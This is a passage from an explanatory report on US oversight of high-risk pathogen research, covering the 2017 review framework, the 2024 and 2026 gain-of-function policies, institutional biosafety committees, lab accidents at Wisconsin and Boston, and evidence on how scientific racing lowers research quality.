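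- The last, referred in 2024, also had a part that the panel found unacceptable. The NIH funded none of it.

The panel was evidently willing to refuse, since it did so in half of its cases. It is unclear how many projects it should have seen. NIH staff decided which projects to refer, and they had to interpret "reasonably anticipated" for themselves. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department had never set a standard for that phrase, so the department could not be sure that it was reviewing everything it should. GAO also noted that the framework did not cover privately funded research. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of a scientists' working group at an arms-control organisation, had been milder in their criticism when the rules came out, saying that the principles were reasonable but the review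 could be stronger.

A refusal also did not necessarily stop an experiment, because the panel decided only whether the health department would fund it. The framework did not prevent applicants from taking the same experiment to a company, a foundation or a foreign government, as Fouchier had done with the European Union. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether anyone did, because the department does not publish the proposals it turned down.

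### A broader policy, overtaken by an executive order

In May 2024 the White House released a policy to replace the 2017 framework and two older policies on dual-use research. According to the University of Utah's procedures for researchers, it sorted risky work into two categories. Universities and funding agencies would oversee Category 1, while the more dangerous Category 2 would also go to a federal department. Science reported that the policy would send more studies to special review than before but was narrower than a version the government had proposed in 2023.

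Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the new policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed the research in the meantime. This uncertainty became more important when the replacement, due in early September 2025, was delayed until 20 July 2026.

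In a June 2025 notice, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, the NIH said it would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other support for such research at least until the new policy was in place. As in 2014, the NIH relied partly on the researchers, telling everyone with an award to review their own projects.

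The NIH and other agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Some antibody research also stopped. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is hardly the most likely cause of a sudden pandemic. That objection is fair for pandemics, but the order was not limited to pandemic threats, and a treatment-resistant strain could still do a great deal of harm.

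### The ban of July 2026

The new policy bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The seven outcomes it lists include making a pathogen more transmissible, weakening vaccine protection, changing which species a pathogen infects, and bringing back an extinct one. The policy also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that natural life uses. Aiming for one of these outcomes is enough for a project to be banned if serious harm could follow. Purely computational work is mostly exempt.

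Research that might lead to one of the outcomes, but may turn out not to, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies can fund it only after a review:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project fits either definition and signs a statement saying so.
2. If it might, a committee at the institution helps the scientist to weigh the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated official certifies the application.
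3. The funding agency checks the statement. If it is interested in paying for the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of banned territory.
4. A single independent body for the whole government makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.

The independent body is the biggest change from the arrangements of 2012 and 2016, when the NIH managed the board that advised on its research and an NIH committee ruled on an NIH grant. ASPR says a federally funded research and development centre will run the new body to keep it independent. Such centres are outside organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. The funding agency still makes the decision, so it could in principle ignore the advice.

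The body may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous. This is the most important check on self-reporting, because a scientist who wrongly answers "no" at the start never reaches the review. But the policy sets no minimum, and even a random audit of 25% would miss three in four wrong answers, although the agency might catch some of them when it checks the application.

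An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by the employer. Agencies must state in each award that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who gets federal money by making a false statement, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf. If experiments unexpectedly produce a banned result, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

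Most of this system is not yet operating. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to explain the rules to institutions, and it gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance for their own missions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still advised them in late November to watch for the guidance, and none appears to have come out by early December. The independent body was due by 18 October, but in early December ASPR was still promising details "at a later date". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the review are in place. Scientists whose work stopped in mid-2025 have therefore waited well over a year for the body that will assess whether it was dangerous.

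### What the 2026 policy asks of private research

A drug company that takes federal life-science money has the same duties under the policy as a university that does. Those duties depend first on whether the institution takes any such money, and then on who pays for the particular project.

| Who does the research | Who pays for the project | Does the ban apply? | What the institution must do |
|---|---|---|---|
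| A university or company that takes federal life-science money | The federal government | Yes | Assess the project, send possible cases for review, and stop if the work turns out to be banned |
| The same university or company | A company, foundation or other non-federal funder | No | Watch for dangerous work and report it every year to its main federal life-science funder |
| A university or company that takes no federal life-science money | Any non-federal funder | No | Nothing, though the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |

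Under the 2014 pause, the government asked privately funded researchers to stop but did not ask what they were doing. Now an institution with federal money must look for such research in all its laboratories and report it to the government. The institution does not have to end the work, but the government encourages it to plan how to prevent and stop dangerous projects.

The industry-funded horsepox work in Canada brought back an extinct pathogen, which is one of the seven outcomes. If an American university with federal grants did similar work today, and serious harm could follow, it would have to report the project but could then lawfully continue. The public might not hear of it, because agencies are to treat these reports as confidential business information where appropriate. A company with no federal life-science money would not have to report at all. The only sanction is that poor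 oversight may count against it if it later applies for federal money.

These rules are harder on universities than on companies, even where the wording is the same, because the threat of losing federal funds works best on the institutions that need them most. A large research university cannot easily give up federal life-science money, and five years without it would be a disaster. A company with one small federal award could decline to renew it and no longer be subject to the rules. It might also be able to put the risky work into a separate subsidiary, since the policy defines an institution as a legal entity, although agencies could rule this out in their guidance.

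The U.S. government acknowledges this gap in a footnote to the policy, explaining that only a new statute could stop all such research by every American organisation. A group of officials from several agencies is to look at ways to manage the privately funded research. The draft biosafety policy that the NIH (2026) released for comment in August would not close the gap either, because it would still be a condition of NIH awards and would apply only to institutions the NIH supports.

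Nobody knows how much research falls in the gap. If Epstein's doubts about private firms are justified, there is very little, and the rules already cover almost everyone who matters. But the officials who would need to confirm this have no right to ask those firms about their research.

### Select-agent law covers companies too

A US law on dangerous pathogens applies equally to a company using its own money and a professor with an NIH grant. It covers select agents, which are listed pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and the most harmful strains of bird flu. Anyone in the country who wants to keep a select agent must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, accept inspections, and have the FBI screen the people with access. Violations can lead to fines and, in some cases, prison, while a researcher who breaks a funding condition mainly risks losing funds. The 2026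 policy does not change this law.

Select-agent law mainly controls who may hold a pathogen and how they must guard it. A few kinds of experiment need advance approval, but a registered laboratory generally does not have to show that its research is worth the risk. The law applies only to pathogens on a list. Highly pathogenic bird flu is on it, so a private firm could not lawfully repeat the H5N1 studies without the government's knowledge. The 2014 pause covered work that would make a seasonal flu strain more dangerous, but seasonal flu is not on the list, so a company paying for such work itself would not have needed to register just to keep the virus it started with.

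The government describes its 2026 policy as a shift from lists to assessing risk. A definition based on risk can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list, or that did not exist until someone made it. But the United States applies this broader definition only through its funding, and the law that companies cannot avoid still uses the narrower list.

The two approaches also differ abroad. Select-agent registration applies to laboratories in the United States, while a funding condition can also apply to a US-funded laboratory in Wuhan or Rotterdam. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern and requires agencies to check that institutions in other foreign countries meet American oversight standards.

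### Too vague, or too weak?

Many scientists think the 2026 policy will stop useful work. The American Society for Microbiology complained that it defines several categories of research broadly, and that ending that research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer that the country invest in safer facilities and training. "I think it [is] intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases, said Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026).

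The U.S. government says that it has replaced several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard" and that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research. The policy also allows for vaccines and other essential medical products.

The wording gives the critics a good case, whatever the intention. "Significant negative societal consequences" can mean a surge in hospital admissions, but also lost trade in an important farm product or the spread of hazardous information. An outcome has "potential" if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes far-fetched possibilities, but two careful experts could easily disagree about a particular experiment. A scientist who gets it wrong may face a five-year ban, since the penalties cover failing to recognise dangerous work as well as deliberately concealing it. Scientists can protect themselves by declaring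 anything doubtful, which could swamp the reviewers, or by avoiding the subject.

The 2026 ban is also unclear about how much a project's benefits count. Under the 2017 framework, the panel could approve a dangerous experiment if the benefits justified it, and it did so twice. The 2026 ban has no such general exception, and its independent review is meant to confirm that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Yet a footnote says that a contribution to vaccines or treatments "should be weighed" against the possible harm. The policy also provides a faster review for emergencies and national security when benefits exceed risks. A good deal of flu research could continue if agencies read the footnote generously, but much of it will end if they read it strictly.

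Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, worries about how agencies could apply the policy. He told Reardon that the "error bars" run "from too permissive to too restrictive". The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that he also had reservations about the executive order in 2025, though he supported it. The objections that the policy is vague and that it is weak are compatible, because an unclear rule may stop a harmless tuberculosis study at a cautious university and let through a dangerous flu study at a careless one.

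Congress has considered several bills, but those that GAO describes in its 2026 report would also work through federal money. Two, introduced in March 2025, would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk research. A Senate bill from February 2025 would ban federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function work. This would go further than the 2026 policy, because a university could lose its grants over a project that a company had paid for. It would not affect a company that had no federal grants.

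The Congressional Research Service also lists the option of limiting where such research can take place, for instance to laboratories that meet set standards for construction and operation. Congress could apply such a limit to every laboratory in the country, much as it did with select agents. It would then have to define the research precisely enough for a criminal court. That is harder than writing a grant condition, and scientists already find the current grant condition too vague.

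## What do institutional biosafety committees catch, and what do they miss?

The federal panel for enhanced pandemic pathogens reviewed only four projects between 2017 and 2024. Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) review far more research, much of it low-risk. Almost every American research university, along with many hospitals and biotechnology companies, must have an IBC as a condition of NIH funding. The committee's main job is to check, before an experiment starts, that the laboratory can contain it.

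### How a committee works

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford University found a way to insert foreign DNA into bacteria. A panel chaired by Berg warned in 1974 that some of the resulting organisms could be hazardous, for instance if antibiotic-resistant bacteria escaped. The next year Berg chaired a meeting at Asilomar in California, where a group of mostly senior scientists worked out an approach to safety. In 1976 the NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. The guidelines are a condition of funding and do not have the force of law. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a bill to create an independent commission to regulate genetic engineering, but major scientific organisations rallied to defeat it, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees*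 (2022).

An institutional biosafety committee must have at least five members, who together can assess genetic engineering and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community, according to the rule quoted in University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership*. Members may not review their own projects. In practice, these outside members are often scientists or biosafety experts. When Congress's auditors surveyed committees for GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987), genetic engineering was the most common background among outside members, although committee chairs rated it the least valuable for an outsider to have. A genetic engineer can follow the science but may not ask the questions that a neighbour of the laboratory would.

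Scientists must submit experiments that use recombinant or synthetic genetic material, unless the guidelines exempt them. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval before they start, while for some others scientists only have to notify the committee when they start. The exemptions are large, and GAO found that by 1987 the guidelines required prior review for only about 16% of the research they had originally covered. The guidelines also don't cover work with unmodified natural pathogens, though many institutions ask their committees to review that work too.

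Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired Virginia Tech's biosafety committee, told Undark that the documents submitted to it ran to 50 to 100 pages each. He gave them to members who knew the subject, or to someone at another institution if no member did. The committee then considered whether the scientist had the experience, training and laboratory space to do the work safely.

An Undark reporter watched three committees at work in New York. Members of one debated whether a study belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2. At Columbia University, an outside member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS viruses could keep them from mingling, the kind of problem these committees are meant to catch early.

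An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) can demand changes, set a higher containment level or refuse approval, but it cannot lower the containment level without permission from the NIH. Its task is to judge containment, not whether the knowledge should exist. If a laboratory can safely hold a more transmissible flu virus, an IBC has no obvious ground to refuse the experiment, even if the published results would help someone make the virus elsewhere. In the mid-2000s federal officials looked to IBCs to review dual-use research as well. Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a bioweapons watchdog, argued that this would be "unsound, and potentially dangerous" because the committees were not ready for it. The quotation comes from a news article that the campaign group GMWatch reposted as *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005).

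NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to report significant problems, violations and research-related illnesses to the NIH within 30 days. They must immediately report a clear exposure at biosafety level 2, and even a potential exposure at levels 3 and 4. According to an NIH reminder to institutions, the agency can respond by suspending or ending an institution's funding for this type of research, or by requiring NIH approval of its recombinant DNA projects in advance.

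### What the surveys found

GAO compared the two sectors directly, though its survey is old. In May 1987 it wrote to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with the NIH, and 261 replied. Of those committees, 205 belonged to institutions that had to follow the guidelines, such as universities with federal grants. The other 56 belonged to companies, most of which followed the guidelines voluntarily.

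| What the chairs reported | Institutions bound by the guidelines | Registered companies |
|---|---|---|
| The committee had adopted emergency plans | 41% | 73% |
| There was a health monitoring programme for staff | 30% | 66% |
| The committee had adopted stricter rules than the NIH's | 20% | 50% |
| The committee had raised containment above the required level | 19% | 36% |
| The committee encouraged open meetings | 9% | 0% |
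| Research that needed review was at least somewhat likely to escape the committee's notice | 35% | 26% |

The companies did better on everything except openness. However, GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing this research had registered a committee. The survey therefore compared companies that had registered voluntarily with institutions that were required to, and the unregistered companies may have been the careless ones. The chairs were also describing their own committees, and nobody checked whether their emergency plans were adequate.

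A committee can review only what scientists tell it about, and the last row of the table points to this weakness. GAO knew from earlier work that researchers at 25 universities were at least contemplating releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment. At 16 of these universities, the committee's chair had reviewed no such proposal and expected none in the next two years. Some of the researchers may have been contemplating releases more than two years away.

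In June 1987 a professor at Montana State University released altered bacteria into elm trees on campus to fight a tree disease, although an official had told him he needed federal approval first. He wrote to the university's biosafety committee only after he had started. He initially called this "civil disobedience" but later admitted he had been wrong. The university's president reprimanded him. The committee eventually decided that the NIH guidelines probably did not apply to his bacteria, although other federal rules did. The risk was low, but the chairman was disappointed with the mild penalty because he feared that researchers would start deciding for themselves which experiments needed review.

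In 2004, Hammond tested the committees' openness by asking for their minutes, which the NIH required them to give the public on request. Undark says he wrote to 390 committees, while The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* says 439 were surveyed, at universities, institutes and companies. Fewer than 5% provided what the Sunshine Project considered adequate public oversight. Many refused to share their minutes, and some seemed to have none. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, could not find any record of its committee meeting.

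Committees and NIH officials replied that many universities had misunderstood guidelines that were broad and open to interpretation. This is a fair answer to some of the refusals, but a much weaker one where a committee had not met. A committee can also be secretive and still review experiments carefully, so the 5% figure measures openness, not safety.

Other researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many respondents did not train their members, and many approved some research without involving the full committee. Both practices broke the NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to make sure that relevant experiments reached the committee. Institutions with defunct committees were unlikely to respond, so the surveys probably understated these problems.

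There is less evidence about whether committee members have enough expertise and time. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, which presents a national survey, starts from the "vast differences" in size, scope and needs among the institutions that do this work. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports on a 2024 survey sent to 1,096 biosafety professionals and committee contacts, of whom 541 answered at least some questions. Institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to do high-risk research. This is reassuring if it means that institutions hire more biosafety staff when their research is riskier, but the survey does not show that larger teams prevent more accidents.

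People on different sides of the debate want stronger committees. At a 2026 meeting between the NIH and Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter rules, one participant asked for IBCs to get resources similar to those of the committees that protect human subjects and laboratory animals (NIH 2026, meeting summary). ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety specialists, told the NIH that it wanted to professionalise the committees but warned against rules that duplicate existing ones.

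Virginia Tech shows that a bad committee can improve. In 2007 the NIH decided that the university's IBC was not working properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman, who had recently joined, said that scientists had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". But the NIH does not routinely look for such problems. Jessica Tucker, a senior official in its Office of Science Policy, told Undark in 2022 that the agency does not conduct audits "because that isn't really our role as a funder".

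Institutional biosafety committees have become more open. In late 2021 Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for their committees' minutes and had received none after six weeks. Four eventually sent them, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. Institutions must now post the minutes of every meeting held since June 2025 on a public website, and the NIH publishes the names of all committee members, according to University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Anyone can now find out whether a committee meets, though redacted minutes may not show how carefully its members consider a project.

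### Two accidents at Wisconsin

In November 2013 a researcher in Yoshihiro Kawaoka's flu laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison dropped a plate and spilled a small amount of altered H5N1 virus. Some splashed onto his protective suit, which did not cover his ankles. A week later a colleague pricked his finger with a needle while working with a different altered strain.

Both accidents carried a low risk of infection, because flu normally spreads through droplets from the airways, not through the skin. The university says neither strain was known to spread between mammals. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers professor who opposes this kind of research, replied that a strain partway to gaining that ability would still be a serious concern. The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* reports their exchange and draws on the letters between the university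 and the NIH.

After the needle prick, the laboratory manager gave the researcher an antiviral drug and a mask and drove him home to spend a week in quarantine. His family moved to a hotel before he arrived, and the university alerted city and state health officials. A biosafety officer described this to the NIH as "an exceptional response".

NIH officials disagreed. They found that the university planned to quarantine every exposed researcher at home, however high the risk. The NIH guidelines allowed home quarantine after low-risk accidents like these two, but required a dedicated facility, such as a hospital isolation room, for a researcher who might have inhaled the virus. One official pointed out that many people live in crowded buildings with shared ventilation. Earlier that year Kawaoka had told the NIH he had access to a quarantine apartment, which the university later called a misunderstanding.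 The NIH also objected to the bare ankles, and to the use of a needle for a task that the laboratory's own procedures did not allow.

A vice chancellor defended the university's home quarantine plan, writing that administrators had consulted health care providers and Wisconsin health officials before choosing it. Rebecca Moritz, who worked in the university's biosafety office at the time, said these outside experts had worried that a researcher quarantined in hospital would endanger staff and occupy a bed that someone else might need. In response to the concern about bare ankles, university representatives said that federal select-agent inspectors had recently visited and had not mentioned bare skin in their report. When the NIH asked the select-agent programme, its staff agreed that bare skin was unacceptable in such a laboratory.

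The NIH then threatened to suspend or end Kawaoka's grant. The university changed its quarantine and clothing rules, and on Christmas Eve the NIH let the work resume. The Intercept and its collaborators had collected more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents on accidents between 2004 and 2021. Of the cases The Intercept examined, Kawaoka's was the only one in which officials threatened to withhold money. After many other accidents, they had sent a short thank-you email. Moritz thought the controversy over gain-of-function research explained the severe response. Tucker denied that the NIH makes such decisions politically.

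GAO's 1987 report lists adopting emergency plans among a biosafety committee's compulsory duties, so local oversight should be able to get a quarantine plan right. In this case an outside agency, the NIH, had to correct the plan, and it noticed the problem only because two minor accidents had drawn its attention. Luckily, the plan was first tested when a researcher pricked a finger, not when one breathed in the virus.

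The system worked in one respect, since the university reported both accidents and fixed the problems the NIH complained about. But the public heard about one accident 18 months later and about the other only in 2021. Officials and scientists spent those years arguing over whether such research was safe, mostly without knowing that accidents with altered H5N1 had happened at one of the two best-known laboratories. Andrea Ladd, the university's director of biological safety, told The Intercept that the flu institute had never had an incident that put public health at risk.

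In another incident, in December 2019, a trainee's air hose came loose in a room where colleagues were handling ferrets from an experiment with altered H5N1, according to a 2023 USA Today report by the journalist Alison Young. The university quarantined the trainee, then ended the quarantine after deciding that there had been no exposure. The NIH did not hear about the incident until February 2020. At this level of containment, the rules require institutions to report even a potential exposure immediately, but the institution makes the first judgment about whether there was one.

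### A hybrid coronavirus in Boston

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University described a hybrid version of the virus that causes COVID-19. They had made it at the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, a high-security centre on campus. The NIH's infectious-disease institute, which had funded some of the group's work, said the scientists should have consulted it first. Other scientists pointed out that the guidance on when to seek approval was unclear, The Intercept reported.

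The university replied that it had met all its obligations. Its biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the research. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself, and that the federal money had only helped develop tools the scientists used. It also said the hybrid was less deadly to mice than the original virus. Critics instead compared the hybrid with the milder variant then in circulation, which was much less deadly to mice than the hybrid.

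Few American laboratories have more local oversight than this one. After a long dispute with residents, the university began posting all its IBC minutes years before the NIH required it. City rules require an independent committee convened by the health commission to approve all research at levels 3 and 4. The city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the highest-risk projects, although by early 2022 it had never done so. Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at the university, told Undark that the local rules do not necessarily make anyone safer. Leon Bethune of the health commission disagreed, saying its inspections provide assurance that federal oversight alone cannot.

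The dispute arose despite all this review because the local reviewers considered whether the laboratory could handle the hybrid safely. The NIH institute wanted to consider whether making it called for the special federal review of enhanced pandemic pathogens. That federal review covered only research that the health department funded, whereas an IBC at a university with NIH money for genetic engineering must review all the university's genetic engineering research, whoever funds it. The committee therefore saw a project that the institute had not seen, but it had no mandate to decide whether the project needed the federal review.

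### Companies and committees for hire

A company must have an IBC if it takes NIH money for research with recombinant DNA. NIH's *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) adds that other funders' conditions or local ordinances may also require one. In Boston and neighbouring Cambridge, anyone who works with recombinant DNA must have an IBC, even a company that pays for all its own research.

Cambridge adopted its rules after a 1976 argument about a new genetics laboratory at Harvard. David Clem, a city councillor, objected that the NIH had "a vested interest" because it would be paying for research it was supposed to police. Few other places adopted similar rules, so a private laboratory in Cambridge could escape its legal duty by moving to a town without them.

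Elsewhere, a company without NIH money can set up a committee voluntarily or leave review to its biological safety officer. Large universities and companies employ these officers to inspect laboratories, advise scientists and prepare projects for review. A university's officer usually works alongside an IBC, but the officer at a company outside the NIH's rules may be the only reviewer. The company's managers can give that officer authority to stop an experiment, but they can also overrule the officer, with no outside member present to object.

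Companies can also hire a committee. Gene therapies and some vaccines use recombinant genetic material, so many of the clinics that test them need an IBC. Undark found that by early 2022 three firms ran more than 1,000 committees between them. Clinical Biosafety Services, which started in 2017 with one client, ran more than 500. It charged around $6,000 a year and paid members about $150 a meeting. A competitor, Advarra, aimed to review proposals within six business days. Its experts each served on hundreds of committees, and it kept a network of people in major cities who could join as community members at short notice.

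NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* sets conditions for using a biosafety committee run by an outside firm. The institution doing the research must itself register the committee and accept the committee's authority. The committee must know the local staff, laboratory and procedures, and someone on site must have the power to carry out its instructions. The committee still needs two unaffiliated members, who should live near the research if the firm is far away.

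A client can still delegate a good deal to the firm that provides its committee. Sabai, one such firm, tells clients that it will manage all correspondence with the NIH and that they need not answer the NIH's emails about their registration (Sabai 2026). Under Sabai's incident guidance, a client's lead scientist must notify the committee of any spill or possible exposure, and the committee decides whether the NIH needs a formal report. This could work better than leaving the decision to the scientist who had the accident, but the firm deciding whether to report a client's accident depends on that client for its fee.

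David Gillum, then the chief safety officer at Arizona State University, thought the hired committees met the NIH's requirements but wondered whether they represented the institution and the community. Firms had invited him to serve as a community member, although he was a prominent biosafety expert. Other critics expect a firm to lose business if it often says no. Daniel Eisenman of Advarra replied that committee members' pay does not depend on their decisions, and that a reputation for rubber-stamping would destroy the value of the firm's reviews.

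Eisenman's argument would be more convincing if clients wanted strict review. A drug company with a valuable trial may want it, because an accident could ruin the product, but a small clinic might just want quick, cheap approval. In any case, the review firms mostly handle clinical trials, so their growth is weak evidence of how companies would review an experiment that made a pathogen more dangerous.

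### Who is more independent?

Most members of a university's IBC work for the university and may need the goodwill of the scientists they review. Adelman was seeking tenure while he chaired his committee, so he needed the approval of senior colleagues while telling some of them that their work was not safe enough. He said these conversations could become confrontational. A hired expert with no career at the university would find it easier to refuse a famous professor, but would be more reluctant to refuse a client who was paying them.

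Ebright has served on the Rutgers committee for two decades and says it functions well, but he thinks the system has a built-in conflict of interest because the institution that wants to do the research also approves it. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, is less worried. She told Undark that institutions have good reasons to avoid a weak committee, since it can get them into trouble, and that in her experience poor programmes are rare. Both could be right about ordinary research, where a university has plenty to lose from an infected student, but most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on people elsewhere.

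A university committee is probably more independent than a company's own safety officer, because it has outside members and must publish its minutes. The difference between a university committee and a hired one is smaller. At an institution bound by the NIH's rules, a hired committee must also publish its minutes, and it is more independent of the scientists but less independent financially. Boston's public committee is more independent than any of these because it neither employs the scientists nor sells them a service, and it has authority over companies too. The NIH is independent of the university but not of the research, much of which it funds.

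### The draft policy of August 2026

In August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace its guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules from genetic engineering to all laboratory biomedical research with biohazards that pose a known or potential risk to human health. That includes natural pathogens and toxins but leaves out genetically modified plants. The funding condition would also widen, so that an institution receiving any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research of this kind, whoever paid for it.

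Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, even for minor accidents that they did not have to report to the NIH. At present an outsider usually has to request the reports from the NIH. Hammond and the arms-control researcher Lynn Klotz used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain some of the reports behind The Intercept's article. NIH (2026) has drafted a compulsory form that requires a plain-language account of what happened, the root cause and the remedy, and names only the lead scientist. Institutions that hire an outside committee would have to post the reports on their own websites rather than leave them with the contractor.

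The form would have made the Wisconsin accidents public much sooner. It would also let companies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which they are likely to have more of than universities. Institutions would write their own redaction criteria, but they could not redact facts that were already public.

Publicity may also discourage reporting. After the 2013 accidents, a training slide at Wisconsin told staff they "cannot have more accidents" but must report even the most minor ones. A young researcher who knows a report will appear online under the supervisor's name has one more reason to keep quiet about a small spill.

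The NIH's proposed changes would let one member or a small group approve some low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf. The current rules do not permit this, though the surveys showed that many committees did it anyway. The change makes sense if members spend the time they save on dangerous projects. But if somebody puts a project in the wrong category at the start, the full committee may never see it. According to the NIH's summary, committees could also lower containment for moderate-risk agents without asking permission, but the NIH would keep its say over first requests for more dangerous agents.

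Under the NIH's draft policy, each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH approval and last four years. *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, from the research-training provider CITI Program, adds that the draft keeps the two outside members on each institutional biosafety committee, requires a biosafety officer at levels 3 and 4, and includes a centre to analyse incident data. Such a centre could spot a piece of equipment that keeps failing at different universities, which no single committee could do.

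Comments closed on 19 October, and the NIH does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The policy would take effect six months after final publication, so it cannot apply before June 2027.

Participants at the Biosafety Now meeting had asked for the policy to become law. The draft is still a funding condition, like the federal ban of July 2026, so it would not bind a company with no NIH money. The NIH has asked the public how it could encourage institutions it does not fund to comply voluntarily.

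## Do career rewards or profits push researchers towards greater risk?

A biosafety committee can act only on the projects scientists propose, and scientists choose projects partly for the rewards. The main reward at a university is credit for a discovery, while at a company it is a product that sells or that investors expect to sell. Either can tempt people to take risks that mostly threaten others.

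### Credit and profit

A scientist earns credit by publishing a result before anyone else. Papers in leading journals help scientists win grants, grants pay for the staff and equipment behind the next papers, and universities consider both papers and grants when they hire and promote. A professor who drops an experiment because it is too dangerous has no paper to publish and gets no credit for restraint, and a rival may publish the result anyway.

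A company earns money from what it sells, so a discovery is worth only as much to it as the resulting product or patent. Young companies often have no profits and depend on investors, who want evidence that profits will come, such as a successful drug trial or an AI model that outperforms its rivals. But a company may also have to recall a product or compensate people it has harmed, and it may lose customers. These losses encourage caution only if managers think that someone would trace the harm back to the company.

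Inventors race for patents, and scientists race for priority, the recognition that goes to whoever publishes a discovery first. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, scholars have worried that patent law, by rewarding the first to file, encourages inventors to rush their applications instead of refining their inventions. Until recently there was little hard evidence on whether either race lowers quality.

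### Racing in structural biology

The best evidence on academic racing comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) reason that a team that spends longer on a project gets a better result but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. Projects that promise the most credit attract the most rivals, so if scientists hurry to avoid being beaten, the most important projects will be the most rushed and the worst done.

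Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The archive records when each team collected its data and submitted its structure, and scores how well the structure fits the data. They selected 20,434 structures that were the first of their kind from nearly 129,000. They estimated how much credit a project promised by predicting its citations from facts scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They counted a project as a race if a second team had already submitted a matching structure when the first team's became public. This measure misses rivals who gave up before submitting.

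Hill and Stein then compared promising projects (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th). The promising projects were over 60% more likely to end in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months faster, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality also dropped when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, so the cause cannot be that careless scientists choose fashionable proteins.

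Adjusting for protein size, since important proteins might be harder to get right, shrank the quality gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These scientists had weaker reasons to race, and only 19% of their structures appeared in a paper, compared with 83% of everyone else's. The quality of their structures also fell on promising proteins, but less steeply, and they spent slightly longer on those proteins instead of hurrying. From this difference, Hill and Stein attribute a quality drop of 0.4 standard deviations to competition, and they think the true effect is probably larger.

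In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists were asked to imagine a project with promising early results. They expected to finish in 11 months if they read that another team was very probably doing similar work, and in 17 months if they read that they were probably alone. Those who read about another team also planned slightly fewer checks. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers, in fields from immunology to optics, found similar results in most fields, although fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted had replied.

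Scientists also seem to fear being scooped more than they should. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, asked 822 structural biologists about the risk of a rival publishing first and compared their answers with data from the archive.

| | What scientists expected | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submitting a paper and publishing it | 27% | 3% |
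| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

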